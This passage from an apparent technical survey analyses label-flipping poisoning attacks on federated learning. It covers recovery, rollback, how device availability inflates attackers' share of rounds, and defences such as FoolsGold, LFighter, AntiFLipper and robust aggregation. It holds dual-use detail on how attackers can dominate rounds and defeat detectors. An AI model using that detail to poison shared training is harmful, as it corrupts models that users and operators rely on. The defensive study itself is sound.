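A 40-point gap shrinks to one point in about six rounds if it halves each round, but takes about 35 if it shrinks by 10% each round. An operator therefore has to measure the recovery rate in its own system, for example by flipping labels in a simulation and counting the rounds until recall returns. The trusted participants must also hold enough examples of every class, or the final rounds may damage rare classes.

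Random selection rarely keeps malicious participants out of all the final rounds. With 5 malicious participants among 50 and five selected per round, the last six rounds include only honest participants in just 4% of runs.

The operator can more easily save the model after each of the last rounds and choose among these *checkpoints*. If damage fades within a round, the operator needs only one checkpoint that follows an honest round. The last ten checkpoints almost always include one when 10% of participants are malicious, but only half the time when 40% are. The operator should compare recall for each class, not overall accuracy, and then test the chosen checkpoint on images not used to choose it, because the highest of ten noisy measurements is likely to be too high. If recovery takes dozens of rounds, neighbouring checkpoints share the damage and choosing among them helps little.

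An operator that identifies malicious participants can exclude them and continue training. Tolpegin and colleagues cite the recovery after early poisoning as a reason to expect this to work. Rahman and colleagues tested a defence against an attack that began at the start of training. On CIFAR-10, the defence had excluded all malicious participants by round 15 or 18 of 100, depending on how the data were distributed, which left more than 80 rounds without them. Excluding participants shortly before release is less useful, because it prevents new damage but does not remove the damage already in the model.

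The alternative is *rollback*, in which the operator restores a checkpoint from before the attack and resumes training without the malicious participants. This also discards honest participants' contributions since the checkpoint, and the operator must know when the attack began. For flipped labels alone, continuing from the current model may take less work, since training on honest data will correct it. Rollback is safer if the participants may also have planted a backdoor, because the operator can't use recall on ordinary images or further honest training to confirm that the backdoor is gone.

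Some models have no final round because their operators keep training them on new data, and releasing new versions, for as long as people use them. Early poisoning then matters too if users already rely on the model, and the average damage over time matters more than the damage in any one version. If attackers add 12 points of damage in 42% of rounds and half the damage survives each round, the formula $L = qJ/(1-\rho)$ gives an average gap of about 10 points. If 90% survives, the average gap is about 50 points. Slow recovery makes the effect of each attack last longer, and damage from successive attacks accumulates.

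## How availability raises the malicious share of a round

The estimate that malicious participants appear in 42% of rounds assumes that the server selects everyone with equal probability. A server that trains on phones can't do this, because it can select only from devices that are ready at the time. If 10% of enrolled phones are malicious and stay online while honest users are using theirs, malicious phones can make up most of the participants in a round.

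Tolpegin and colleagues model this with an *availability* parameter, $\alpha$. Whenever the server fills a place in a round, it picks a malicious participant with probability $\alpha$ and an honest one with probability $1-\alpha$. The malicious share $m$ describes who has enrolled, whereas $\alpha$ describes who gets into a round. If each malicious participant is $w$ times as likely to be available as an honest one, then in a large population

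$$\alpha = \frac{wm}{wm + 1 - m}$$

When malicious and honest participants are equally available, $w$ is 1 and $\alpha$ equals $m$. With $m = 10\%$, malicious participants must be 13.5 times as available as honest ones to reach $\alpha = 0.6$, and 81 times as available to reach $\alpha = 0.9$. Where hospitals or banks all take part in every round, malicious participants cannot be more available than honest ones.

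### Which devices the server can choose from

*Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that Google built and used for applications including its Android keyboard, Gboard. A phone checks in to train only while it is idle, charging and connected to an unmetered network such as wi-fi, and it stops if any of these conditions lapses. The server selects a few hundred devices per round by reservoir sampling, which gives every device that has checked in the same chance. Selection is therefore random among the devices present, but not among all enrolled devices.

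Device availability varies with the time of day. In a mainly American population, Bonawitz and colleagues saw four times as many devices taking part at the busiest hour as at the quietest, because phones are more often idle and charging at night. *FedScale* (2021) reports a similar daily cycle in a week of records from 136,000 users, with each device available only for short periods. If malicious phones charge around the clock while honest availability falls to a quarter of its peak, then $w$ is 4, and a malicious share of 10% gives an $\alpha$ of 0.31.

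Over a whole training run, the advantage can be larger. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a Japanese keyboard model that Google trained on its older system for 38 days. Of the 35.5 million devices that were available at some point, 8.5 million contributed, 20.5 million never received a task from the server, and 6.5 million received one but never completed it. Devices that were available more often, or at unpopular times, were more likely to take part.

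The run had 3,000 rounds of 6,500 devices, or 19.5 million places, an average of 0.55 per available device. Google limits how often a device may contribute; for an English model, the limit was once every six days. If the Japanese model had the same limit, a device that was always available could have taken part seven times, about 13 times the average. At most, 1% of devices could then have filled about 13% of the places, and only if the server had selected them at every opportunity.

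### Malicious majorities and their cap

In a round of five participants, as in the 2020 experiments, at least three must be malicious to form a majority. The probability of this is

$$P(\text{majority}) = \sum_{j=3}^{5}\binom{5}{j}\alpha^j(1-\alpha)^{5-j}$$

This gives 68% at $\alpha = 0.6$, 84% at 0.7, 94% at 0.8 and 99% at 0.9. With equal availability and a malicious share of 10%, it happens in fewer than one round in 200.

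A round can't contain more malicious participants than the attacker controls, however high $\alpha$ is. With $N$ enrolled participants and $k$ places, the malicious share of a round is at most $Nm/k$. The table shows this cap for 50 enrolled participants and five places.

| Malicious among 50 | Highest possible round share | Average per round, equal availability | Average at α = 0.6 | Average at α = 0.9 | Malicious majority at α = 0.6 / 0.9 |
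|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2%) | 20% | 0.1 | 0.99 | 1.00 | never |
| 2 (4%) | 40% | 0.2 | 1.90 | 2.00 | never |
| 5 (10%) | 100% | 0.5 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 68% / 99% of rounds |
| 10 (20%) | 100% | 1.0 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 68% / 99% of rounds |

The cap explains why Tolpegin and colleagues found that changing $\alpha$ made little difference when fewer than 10% of participants were malicious. They tested only values of 0.6 and above, at which a single malicious participant takes part in 99% of rounds, so raising $\alpha$ further changes almost nothing. With equal availability, the same participant would take part in only 10% of rounds, so their result does not show that availability is harmless at these shares.

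Five and ten malicious participants give the same results at $\alpha = 0.6$ and at $\alpha = 0.9$. Once the attacker has enough participants to fill a round, the average malicious share of a round and the chance of a malicious majority depend only on $\alpha$. Enrolling more malicious participants then helps the attacker only if it makes a high $\alpha$ easier to reach. To reach an $\alpha$ of 0.6, malicious participants must be 13.5 times as available as honest ones if they make up 10% of participants, but only six times as available if they make up 20%.

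### The effect on recall

Tolpegin and colleagues tested availability in attacks that began at round 75 and continued to the end of training. They averaged recall on the source class over the last 125 rounds, so the result does not depend on who took part in the final round. When at least 10% of participants were malicious, recall could fall by more than 20 points. The loss was largest at $\alpha = 0.9$ and shrank with each step down to 0.6. With equal availability and a malicious share of 10%, recall had fallen by 2 to 16 points, although that was measured at the end of training. Each availability setting had only three runs, compared with ten in most of the study's other experiments, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

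Higher availability also leaves fewer rounds in which the model could recover. Honest participants are in the majority in about 40 of the last 125 rounds at $\alpha = 0.6$, but in only about one at $\alpha = 0.9$.

The swings described earlier, of up to 40 to 60 points between consecutive rounds, occurred when the number of malicious participants changed by three or four. Each figure is an average over all pairs of consecutive rounds with the same change, taken from several runs. A rise of four requires going from at most one malicious participant to at least four, so the largest swings are between nearly clean rounds and almost entirely poisoned ones.

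How often such swings occur depends on availability. If the server fills each round independently, the number of malicious participants rises by three or four in about 5% of rounds at $\alpha = 0.6$ and 0.5% at 0.9. An operator who watches for sudden drops in class recall would therefore notice an intermittent attack more easily than one that keeps recall low throughout. Comparing recall with its level before the attack would reveal both kinds of attack.

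### Larger rounds

An operator can make chance majorities rarer by selecting more participants per round. Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, calculated how many are enough. Over $R$ rounds, and with $m$ below one half, no round has a malicious majority with probability at least $p$ if

$$k \ge \left\lceil \frac{1}{D}\ln\frac{4R}{1-p} \right\rceil + 2, \qquad D = -\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\big(4m(1-m)\big)$$

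With a malicious share of 10%, 500 rounds and $p = 99\%$, the server needs to select 26 participants. With a malicious share of 20%, it needs 57. The number grows slowly with the length of training. At a share of 10%, going from 500 to 1,500 rounds raises it from 26 to 29.

Allouah and colleagues also tested small rounds on images of handwritten characters, with 30 of 150 participants malicious. Training failed when the server selected fewer than 30 participants per round, even though it used a rule designed to limit malicious updates. The attackers sent manipulated updates, which can do more damage than flipped labels, so label flipping may not have the same threshold.

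The formula assumes that the server selects uniformly from all participants. If availability is unequal, $\alpha$ must replace $m$. At $\alpha = 0.31$, the value for the quiet hours in the example above, the required number rises from 26 to 155. When $\alpha$ exceeds one half and the attacker has enough participants, larger rounds make a malicious majority more likely. At $\alpha = 0.6$, malicious participants have a majority in 68% of rounds of five and 90% of rounds of 50.

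A defence that tolerates a malicious minority is just as sensitive to availability. *FedVal* (2023) considers a defence that tolerates up to 40% malicious participants in rounds of 30, with 10% malicious overall. Its calculation counts rounds with nine or more malicious participants, although nine is only 30% of the round. The chance of at least one such round in 1,000 is 87%. A round needs thirteen malicious participants to exceed 40%, and the chance of that happening in 1,000 rounds is about 0.2%. But if malicious participants are four times as available as honest ones, thirteen or more appear in about one round in ten.

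Larger rounds still help against a small group, because they lower the maximum share of a round that the group can make up. If five of 50 participants are malicious, they can never form a majority in a round of 11, whatever their availability. Larger rounds offer little protection when the participants are millions of phones. Google's system had about 10 million daily active devices in 2019, and 1% of them would be 100,000 devices, far more than needed to fill a round of 6,500.

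Each added participant also uses computing time and communication, and brings less benefit than the last. Bonawitz and colleagues found that a few hundred devices per round were enough for most models to learn at close to full speed. Some of the resources needed for secure aggregation grow with the square of the number of participants, so Bonawitz and colleagues split large rounds into groups and aggregated each group separately. Allouah and colleagues also found diminishing returns for robustness. When 20% of 1,000 participants are malicious, selecting about a fifth of all participants already achieves an error of the best possible order.

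### A wider pool and equal turns

Looser eligibility rules would let more honest devices take part at quiet times. *FLeet* (2020) describes a system that trains on fresh data by dropping the requirement for phones to be idle, charging and on wi-fi. Having more devices available would also reduce the share of each round held by an attacker who is always online. *FLINT* (2023) lets operators adapt the rules to the model, so that phones need not be charging to train a small model but should have more than 80% battery to train a demanding one. Looser rules may slow down users' phones or use up their battery and mobile data. An operator could instead hold rounds only when many devices are online, but training would be slower.

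Limits on how often a device takes part address the advantage more directly. Google introduced them for privacy, because a model reveals less about someone whose data it uses less often. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, describe a timer on each phone that makes it wait at least 24 hours before taking part again. If a device has to wait $s$ rounds, then over a long run the average round share is at most

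$$\frac{Nm}{ks}$$

The longest wait that still leaves enough devices to fill every round is $s = N/k$. The bound then equals $m$, so availability no longer raises the average. With a shorter wait, devices that are available more often keep some advantage. For a Spanish keyboard model with about 4.2 million devices and 6,500 devices per round, the longest possible wait was 647 rounds, but the 24-hour timer produced a minimum wait of 313. An always-available device could therefore take part about twice as often as it would if all devices took equal turns.

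The limit applies to the average across rounds, so a single round can exceed it. With five malicious participants among 50 and a wait of ten rounds, all five could still appear in the same round and none in the other nine. If damage fades quickly, this matters mainly when the poisoned round comes just before the model is released. A small population also limits the length of the wait. With a million devices and rounds of 6,500, the wait can't exceed 153 rounds. Smaller rounds would allow a longer wait, but they would make a malicious majority more likely to occur by chance.

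Enforcement is also a weakness. In the scheme in *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (2025), each participant keeps its own record of when it last took part. This works against label flippers who leave the software unchanged, but not against attackers who modify it.

Google's newer system gives devices equal turns regardless of which ones are online during a round. Each device encrypts its training data and uploads it once. The server later trains on it inside *trusted execution environments*, sealed areas of a processor that hide data from the server's operator. For a Japanese keyboard model, Daly and colleagues collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all evenly. For an English model, the new system cut the maximum number of times any device took part in 5,000 rounds from eight to three.

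Being always online gives a device little advantage under this scheme, since each device only needs to be available long enough to upload once. Participants no longer compute their own updates, so they can't manipulate them directly, but they can still upload falsely labelled data. However, users have to trust the hardware, which has known security weaknesses, and their data leave the phone in encrypted form. Daly and colleagues have so far used the system for models of up to 10 million parameters. Training must finish before the decryption keys expire, which limits how long the server can wait for more devices to upload.

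### Identity checks

Giving each device equal turns does not help if one attacker can create any number of fake devices. Bonawitz and colleagues wanted phones to take part anonymously, so they used *remote attestation* rather than checking who owned each phone. In remote attestation, a phone provides evidence that it is a genuine device running the genuine application. This makes each malicious participant harder to add and so limits how many an attacker can control.

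A genuine phone with flipped labels still passes this check. Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledge that someone with many unmodified phones could steer a model, but they do not address this threat. Checking users' identities could limit how many phones each person enrols, but it would give up the anonymity the system was designed to provide. Software checks are also incomplete. Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024) write in *Federated Learning in Practice* that verifying the work done on phones can be difficult, and they list mutual attestation between phones and servers as a goal for future systems. Identity checks are easier among hospitals or banks, which usually know their partners and can agree by contract who may take part.

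## Telling poisoned updates from honest ones

Detection methods assume that flipped labels leave a recognisable trace in the updates a participant sends. The trace is clearest at the model's outputs for the source and target classes, where honest and malicious participants train the model in opposite directions. A server can measure this trace for each participant and ignore those who stand out. But this only shows that some participants differ from others, so the server needs a further assumption to decide which are malicious, for example that attackers are a minority or that they resemble one another. Most detection failures occur when that assumption is wrong.

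### Projecting updates onto two components

The method that Tolpegin and colleagues proposed in 2020 takes the updates from a series of rounds as its input. The server then

1. subtracts the global model's parameters from those in each update,
2. keeps only the differences at the output for the suspected source class,
3. standardises each parameter, so that it has a mean of zero and a variance of one across all updates, and
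4. reduces each update to two numbers by *principal component analysis*.

Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the updates vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation. Each update becomes a point on a plane, and the operator looks for two separate clusters. If the source class is unknown, the server repeats the procedure for every class. This takes only ten runs for CIFAR-10, because each run covers all possible target classes.

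Tolpegin and colleagues pooled the updates from 190 rounds, or about 950 updates at five per round. With 2% of participants malicious, only about 19 of these would have been poisoned, but they still formed a visibly separate cluster. The same happened at 4%, 10% and 20%, on both CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. The clusters stayed distinct even though honest updates change as the model improves, which could have blurred them when rounds were pooled.

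The evidence consists of eight scatter plots. The paper gives no error rates and no rule for separating the clusters, so readers cannot tell how many honest participants an operator would have excluded. The data were also IID, which makes honest updates similar to one another.

A short calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a share $m$ of the updates is malicious, and they lie a distance $d$ from the honest ones on average. The attack then adds

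$$m(1-m)\,d^2$$

to the variance in that direction. If honest updates have a variance of 1 and $d$ is 5, the total is about 1.5 with 2% malicious updates and 5 with 20%. With IID data, this may well be the direction of greatest variation. But if differences in honest participants' data produce a variance of 9 in two other directions, the two components will show those differences, and the attack may not appear in the plot at all.

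Li and colleagues observed this problem on Fashion-MNIST, using three components instead of two. The malicious updates lay far from the honest ones when the data was IID, but with uneven data the honest updates were so scattered that the malicious ones no longer stood out. This evidence also consists of plots, without error rates.

### Penalising participants who resemble each other

*Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) introduced FoolsGold, which identifies attackers by how similar their updates are to each other instead of how unusual they are. It assumes that attackers with a common goal send more similar updates than honest participants, whose data differ. It is meant for attackers who run many accounts, or *sybils*, and may therefore outnumber honest participants.

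The server adds up all the updates that participant $i$ has sent so far to get a history $H_i$. It then computes the cosine similarity between every pair of histories:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{H_i \cdot H_j}{\lVert H_i\rVert\,\lVert H_j\rVert}$$

This is 1 if the two histories point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For neural networks, the calculation uses only the output layer. A correction reduces $c_{ij}$ if participant $j$ has a closer match than $i$ does, which protects honest participants who happen to resemble an attacker. Each participant then gets a preliminary weight of

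$$\alpha_i = 1 - \max_j c_{ij}$$

The server divides these weights by the largest one, then replaces each scaled weight $\alpha_i$ with $\ln\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i} + 0.5$, cut off at 0 and 1. This sets most weights to 0 or 1, because those below about 0.38 become 0 and those above about 0.62 become 1.

Suppose two attackers have a similarity of 0.95 to each other, while no honest participant has a similarity above 0.2 with anyone. The attackers get preliminary weights of 0.05, and the honest participants get at least 0.8. After the remaining steps, the attackers have no weight and the honest participants have full weight.

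Fung and colleagues tested label flipping on MNIST with ten honest participants, each holding images of a single digit. Without a defence, one attacker who relabelled 1s as 7s reduced recall on 1s from 96.5% to 60.7%, and two attackers reduced it to zero. FoolsGold prevented the attack even when 990 malicious accounts joined the ten honest participants. It performed worst against a single attacker, because it detects attackers by the similarity between their updates. Fung and colleagues therefore suggest combining it with a rule that removes outlying updates. In one single-attacker test on network intrusion records, FoolsGold also wrongly penalised an honest participant because its updates resembled the attacker's.

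FoolsGold can fail completely when honest participants are the ones who resemble each other. Rahman and colleagues tested it on IID MNIST data with 40 of 100 participants malicious. The attackers swapped all labels in pairs (0 with 1, 2 with 3, and so on). Mean accuracy over 200 rounds was 51.85% with plain averaging and 0.36% with FoolsGold. Random guessing would give about 10%, so the model must have learned the swapped labels. FoolsGold had evidently suppressed the honest participants and kept at least some of the attackers.

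Rahman and colleagues explain only a similar collapse to 3.58% on non-IID data, attributing it to variation among honest updates. In tests on IID MNIST data, Jebreel and colleagues found that the attack success rate under FoolsGold was close to 100%. Their explanation is that handwritten digits vary little, so honest participants with random samples send nearly identical updates, which FoolsGold penalises.

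The rescaling step can exclude honest participants and give attackers full weight because of a tiny difference in similarity. Suppose honest participants have a similarity of 0.995 with their closest match and attackers have a similarity of 0.98. The preliminary weights are 0.005 and 0.02, which become 0.25 and 1 after division by the largest. The final weights are 0 for honest participants and 1 for attackers. The error may also reinforce itself, because once the model has learned false labels, honest participants all have the same large errors to correct, and their updates may become even more alike.

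Fung and colleagues had found attack success rates below 1% on MNIST even when everyone held IID data. The disagreement may be due to differences between the experiments. Fung and colleagues had only ten honest participants, and in their basic set-up each trained on one small batch per round. Jebreel and colleagues and Rahman and colleagues used 100 participants, each making three passes over its data. Longer training averages out random differences between honest updates, and a larger group makes it more likely that each participant's update closely resembles another's.

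### Clustering the outputs under attack

Jebreel and colleagues developed a method for label flipping that they later named LFighter. In each round, the server

1. measures the length of each participant's gradient at every output, adds up the lengths across participants, and treats the two outputs with the largest totals as the suspected source and target,
2. divides the participants into two clusters according to their gradients at these two outputs, and
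3. drops one cluster and averages the updates in the other.

To choose which cluster to drop, the server finds the largest angle between each update and any other in its cluster. It then scores each cluster by averaging these angles and multiplying the average by the cluster's share of all participants. The server treats the cluster with the lower score, which is the smaller or more tightly packed one, as suspect.

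For example, suppose 8 of 20 participants are malicious. If the average largest angle is 40° among them and 90° among honest participants, the scores are $0.4 \times 40 = 16$ and $0.6 \times 90 = 54$, and the server drops the malicious cluster. If the clustering separates the two groups perfectly, and their average largest angles are $a_M$ and $a_H$, the server makes the right choice as long as

$$m < \frac{a_H}{a_H + a_M}$$

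where $m$ is the share of malicious participants in the round. The limit is one half if both clusters are equally tight, and 69% in this example. LFighter can therefore tolerate a malicious majority in principle, provided the attackers are more alike than the honest participants. Jebreel and colleagues tested it with up to 50% malicious.

In a CIFAR-10 experiment with 20 participants, the attackers relabelled dogs as cats. With IID data, LFighter excluded all the attackers and no honest participants, even when half the participants were malicious. With mildly uneven data and 40% malicious participants, recall on dogs fluctuated less between rounds with LFighter. Its standard deviation was 15% of its mean, compared with 28% with plain averaging and 26% with FoolsGold. FoolsGold compares the entire output layer, where differences between honest datasets can hide the attack, whereas LFighter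 considers only the two outputs where the attack is strongest.

LFighter always sorts updates into two clusters and drops one, even in rounds where nobody is malicious. This does little harm when data are IID, because the remaining participants hold the same kinds of examples. Consistent with this, when Jebreel and colleagues ran LFighter without attackers, recall on dogs was as stable as with plain averaging. With very uneven data, the dropped cluster could include most of the participants who hold a particular class.

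Jebreel and colleagues use a different procedure when each participant holds only one class. Updates then form a separate cluster for each class, and the server uses an algorithm that determines the number of clusters. In their MNIST test, participants who had relabelled 7s as 1s formed a cluster near the honest holders of 1s. The server drops the smaller of two neighbouring clusters, which in this test excluded no honest participants. To catch a lone attacker, it also drops any update that belongs to no cluster. It would probably also drop the update of an honest participant who is the only one with a certain class.

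The server needs an estimate of how uneven the data are to choose between the two procedures. It can ask participants which classes they hold, or infer this from the signs of their gradients, as Perifanis and Pavlidis did.

### Asking participants how well the model fits their labels

In AntiFLipper, a method by Rahman and colleagues, each participant tests the global model on its own labelled data and reports the accuracy. The method uses these reports instead of examining updates. If honest participants have contributed most of the training, the model's predictions should match their labels more often than flipped ones.

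All $N$ participants start with a trust score of $1/N$. Let $a_j$ be the accuracy that participant $j$ reports and $\bar a$ the average over all participants not yet excluded. After each round, the server changes the score $\tau_j$ by

$$\pm\, 0.1\,(a_j - \bar a)^2$$

adding this amount if the accuracy is at or above average and subtracting it if it is below. It sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest to add up to one. From the third round on, it counts how often each score falls below 0.0005, and after six such rounds it excludes the participant permanently. The remaining participants' models enter the average in proportion to their trust.

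Suppose 8 of 20 participants have swapped all their labels, and the global model's predictions match 70% of honest labels and 10% of swapped ones. The average match across participants is 46%, so each attacker is 36 points below average. An attacker starts with a trust of 0.05 and loses about 0.013 per round. At this rate, its trust reaches zero in the fifth round, and the server excludes it in the tenth.

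In tests by Rahman and colleagues, AntiFLipper excluded every attacker and no honest participants. On MNIST, this took 9 rounds with IID data and 11 with non-IID data, close to the method's minimum of 8.

AntiFLipper can easily detect attackers who swap every label. If the attackers in the example had relabelled only one class in ten, their accuracy would have been 6 points below honest participants' instead of 60. The penalty depends on the square of the deviation, so it would have been 100 times smaller. Their trust would have lasted about 400 rounds, four times the length of the CIFAR-10 runs. The tests therefore provide little evidence about attacks on a single pair of classes. In general, weaker or more varied flipping is harder to detect, though it usually does less damage.

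AntiFLipper also depends on participants reporting their accuracy truthfully. Rahman and colleagues assume that participants run protected software, such as an application that passes remote attestation. This assumption is reasonable for an attacker who changes only labels, because genuine software will measure a low accuracy on false labels. An attacker who can alter the software could report an average score. The reports also reveal something about each participant's data, especially if the dataset is small or unusual.

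Tian, Zhang and colleagues, in *Defending against Data Poisoning Attacks*, describe an earlier scheme in which participants also do the evaluation. The server judges updates from their reports, which doubles the usual communication. In AntiFLipper, participants evaluate the global model they already receive, so each sends only one extra number. Rahman and colleagues estimate that this evaluation increases each participant's computation by about 11%.

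### The methods compared

Rahman and colleagues ran all four methods against the same attack, in which 40% of participants were malicious and swapped all labels in pairs. They also tested FLAME, which clusters whole updates and adds random noise to the model. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Method | MNIST, IID | MNIST, non-IID | CIFAR-10, IID | CIFAR-10, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 51.85 | 53.99 | 47.21 | 50.95 |
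| Principal components (2020) | 97.45 | 96.80 | 70.28 | 53.58 |
| FoolsGold | 0.36 | 3.58 | 70.13 | 56.01 |
| LFighter | 97.45 | 96.76 | 69.96 | 64.58 |
| FLAME | 97.44 | 97.03 | 67.30 | 37.77 |
| AntiFLipper | 97.06 | 96.77 | 70.09 | 68.23 |

On IID CIFAR-10, the four main methods are within 0.4 points of each other, but they differ more on uneven data. There, the principal-component method does little better than plain averaging, as the calculation of variances would suggest. FLAME does considerably worse, so it probably removed useful honest updates.

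AntiFLipper has the highest accuracy on non-IID CIFAR-10, but its lead of less than four points over LFighter is weak evidence that it is the better defence. Each figure is an average over all rounds, so it depends on both the quality of the final model and how quickly the model improved. Rahman and colleagues do not report how much results vary between runs. On IID CIFAR-10, AntiFLipper's accuracy was 74.81% when participants evaluated the model on a tenth of their data and 70.09% when they used all of it. Evaluating on less data should not improve detection, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

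AntiFLipper's advantage in server computing time is clearer. On IID CIFAR-10, it took 48 milliseconds per round to combine the updates, compared with 355 for the principal-component method and 468 for LFighter. These times exclude the participants' own evaluations.

Other recent detectors use more information. According to Rahman and colleagues, FLGT (2025) derives a trusted direction from similarities between last-layer updates, while FedAlign (2026) combines checks on gradients, accuracy and the distribution of data. Both require the server to inspect updates or collect additional statistics. Rahman and colleagues tested neither, so the table does not show whether the extra information helps.

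### Checking updates against clean data

A server can use its own correctly labelled examples to help determine which labels are right. The Honest Score method by Li and colleagues uses a clean set with equal numbers of examples from each class. In their tests, the set was 5% the size of the training data, or about 3,000 images for MNIST.

The server measures the accuracy of each participant's model on every class. It also measures the global model's accuracy $A_c$ on each class $c$ and assigns the class a risk of $1 - A_c$. If $A_{i,c}$ is the accuracy of participant $i$'s model, the participant's score is

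$$S_i = \sum_c A_{i,c}\,(1 - A_c)$$

The server averages only the updates with the highest scores. In an example by Li and colleagues, the global model recognises three classes with accuracies of 0.24, 0.55 and 0.57. One participant's model has accuracies of 0.71, 0.82 and 0.65, and another's has 0.41, 0.80 and 0.97. Both average 0.73, so overall accuracy doesn't distinguish them. The second model's weighted score is lower, at 1.09 compared with 1.19, because it is less accurate on the first class, which the global model recognises least accurately.

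Li and colleagues compared this method with FLTrust, which also relies on clean data. They used Fashion-MNIST with uneven data, and the attackers relabelled sandals as bags. The table shows recall on sandals.

| Malicious participants | FLTrust | Honest Score |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 36.6% | 71.1% |
| 25% | 23.4% | 78.0% |
| 35% | 23.9% | 74.6% |

Clean data on the server are not enough to identify poisoned updates, because when participants' data are uneven, an honest update can differ from the server's as much as a poisoned one. In an MNIST experiment with IID data, FLTrust had reduced the attackers' combined weight to zero by round 90. With uneven data, the attackers still had 10% of the weight in round 100.

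In Li and colleagues' Honest Score experiments, all the attackers came from one group of participants with similar data, so the results do not show how the method would treat honest participants with the same kind of data. Recall was also poor for some classes that nobody attacked. For pullovers, it was 41% in one Fashion-MNIST test, compared with 64% under plain averaging with IID data and no attack. The method also requires knowing how many participants are malicious, because the server excludes a fixed share each round. If the clean set contains errors in the attacked class, the scores can favour the attackers.

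A more basic objection is that many operators have no such dataset. Jebreel and colleagues point out that building a realistic one requires knowing what participants' data look like, which federated learning is supposed to keep from the server. Tian and colleagues consider the requirement infeasible. It may be easier to meet for hospitals that can agree on a shared set of test scans than for an application that learns from private messages.

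### When honest participants look malicious

Every method above can exclude honest participants, and those with rare data are often at greatest risk. In the earlier hospital example, the specialist centre's update would differ from all the others even if every label were correct. Excluding it would remove 80% of the model's examples of the rare disease, which could do as much harm as an attack.

AntiFLipper can make the same mistake if a participant mainly holds classes that the global model finds difficult. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that persistently unusual data or accidental label errors can be indistinguishable from an attack. They tested only moderately uneven data. Participants are excluded only after six low scores, so one bad round is not enough, but the count never resets. An honest participant whose trust falls below the threshold in one round out of 50 would be excluded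 after 300 rounds on average.

False alarms also matter more when attackers are rare. Suppose a detector catches 95% of attackers but flags 5% of honest participants. The table shows what it would do among 1,000 participants.

| Malicious participants | Attackers flagged | Honest participants flagged | Honest share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 (40%) | 380 | 30 | 7% |
| 10 (1%) | 9.5 | 49.5 | 84% |

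A detector that seems precise when 40% of participants are malicious could exclude mostly honest ones when 1% are. An operator should measure how many participants the detector flags in a simulation without an attack, and check whether those participants hold a disproportionate share of any class. If a suspicion is wrong, reducing the participant's weight, or asking for a review of its labels where that is possible, does less harm than permanent exclusion.

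### Detection under secure aggregation

The principal-component method, FoolsGold, LFighter and Honest Score all examine individual updates, which secure aggregation hides from the server. Fung and colleagues state that FoolsGold assumes the server does not use secure aggregation.

The server still sees the sum of the updates, but the sum can't replace the individual updates. In the earlier example with one attacker among five participants, the average gradient at the airplane output was −0.10. Five honest participants would produce the same average if the model already gave the airplane class a probability of 0.9 on their airplane images. From this average alone, the server couldn't tell an attack from a model that had learned its task well.

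Operators who want both privacy and detection can do some of the comparison on encrypted updates. Rahman and colleagues cite a defence by Shen and colleagues (2024) that combines secure aggregation with *homomorphic encryption*, a way to calculate on data without decrypting them. The defence offers stronger confidentiality but requires more computation.

AntiFLipper identifies suspects from the accuracy reports alone, so it might work alongside secure aggregation. Each participant would have to multiply its model's parameters by its assigned weight before encrypting them, so that the sum is correctly weighted. Rahman and colleagues have not tested this combination. The server couldn't check whether a participant had applied the right weight, so this step would rely on the same protected software as the accuracy reports.

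## Robust aggregation compared with plain averaging

A server can limit the effect of malicious updates without identifying who sent them by replacing the average with a *robust aggregator*, a rule whose result a few extreme values cannot move far. Researchers designed most robust aggregators to withstand Byzantine participants, who can send arbitrary updates. Against label flipping, a weaker attack, a robust aggregator can do worse than plain averaging.

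### Five rules and a small example

The *coordinate-wise median* and the *trimmed mean* treat each parameter separately. The median keeps the middle value, and the trimmed mean drops equal numbers of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest.

*Krum* keeps one participant's entire update. For $n$ participants and an assumed maximum of $f$ malicious ones, the server sums each update's squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours and picks the update with the lowest total.

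*FABA* computes the average, discards the update furthest from it, and repeats this until it has removed as many updates as it expects malicious participants. It then averages the remainder. *Centred clipping* discards nobody. It starts from a reference point $v$, such as the previous round's result, and shortens any update $y_i$ that lies further from it than a radius $\tau$:

$$v' = v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - v)\,\min\!\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert y_i - v\rVert}\right)$$

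Suppose four honest participants with images of airplanes send gradients of (−0.30, 0.20), (−0.25, 0.15), (−0.35, 0.25) and (−0.10, 0.20) for the airplane and bird outputs. A fifth participant has relabelled its airplanes as birds and sends (0.70, −0.80). The server is set to allow for one malicious participant. For centred clipping, it starts from the average of the four honest gradients and uses a clipping radius of 0.2.

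| Rule | Airplane output | Bird output |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the honest four | −0.25 | 0.20 |
| Plain average of all five | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| Median | −0.25 | 0.20 |
| Trimmed mean | −0.22 | 0.18 |
| Krum | −0.30 | 0.20 |
| FABA | −0.25 | 0.20 |
| Centred clipping | −0.22 | 0.17 |

All five robust rules come close to the honest average, while the plain average loses most of the signal at the airplane output and all of it at the bird output. The robust rules succeed because the honest participants nearly agree. Zhang and colleagues list IID data among the assumptions behind the median, the trimmed mean and Krum.

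### The argument for plain averaging

Peng and colleagues argue that when participants' data are very uneven, plain averaging can withstand flipped labels better than robust rules do. They compare $\xi$, the greatest distance between any honest participant's gradient and the average honest gradient, with $A$, the greatest distance between any poisoned gradient and that same average. Uneven data make $\xi$ large. $A$ is bounded because malicious participants follow the training program and no entry of $p-y$ exceeds 1 in absolute value.

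Let $\delta$ be the fraction of participants who are malicious, $\bar y$ the average honest gradient and $\tilde y$ the average poisoned one. The plain average of all gradients misses the honest average by

$$(1-\delta)\,\bar y + \delta\,\tilde y - \bar y = \delta\,(\tilde y - \bar y)$$

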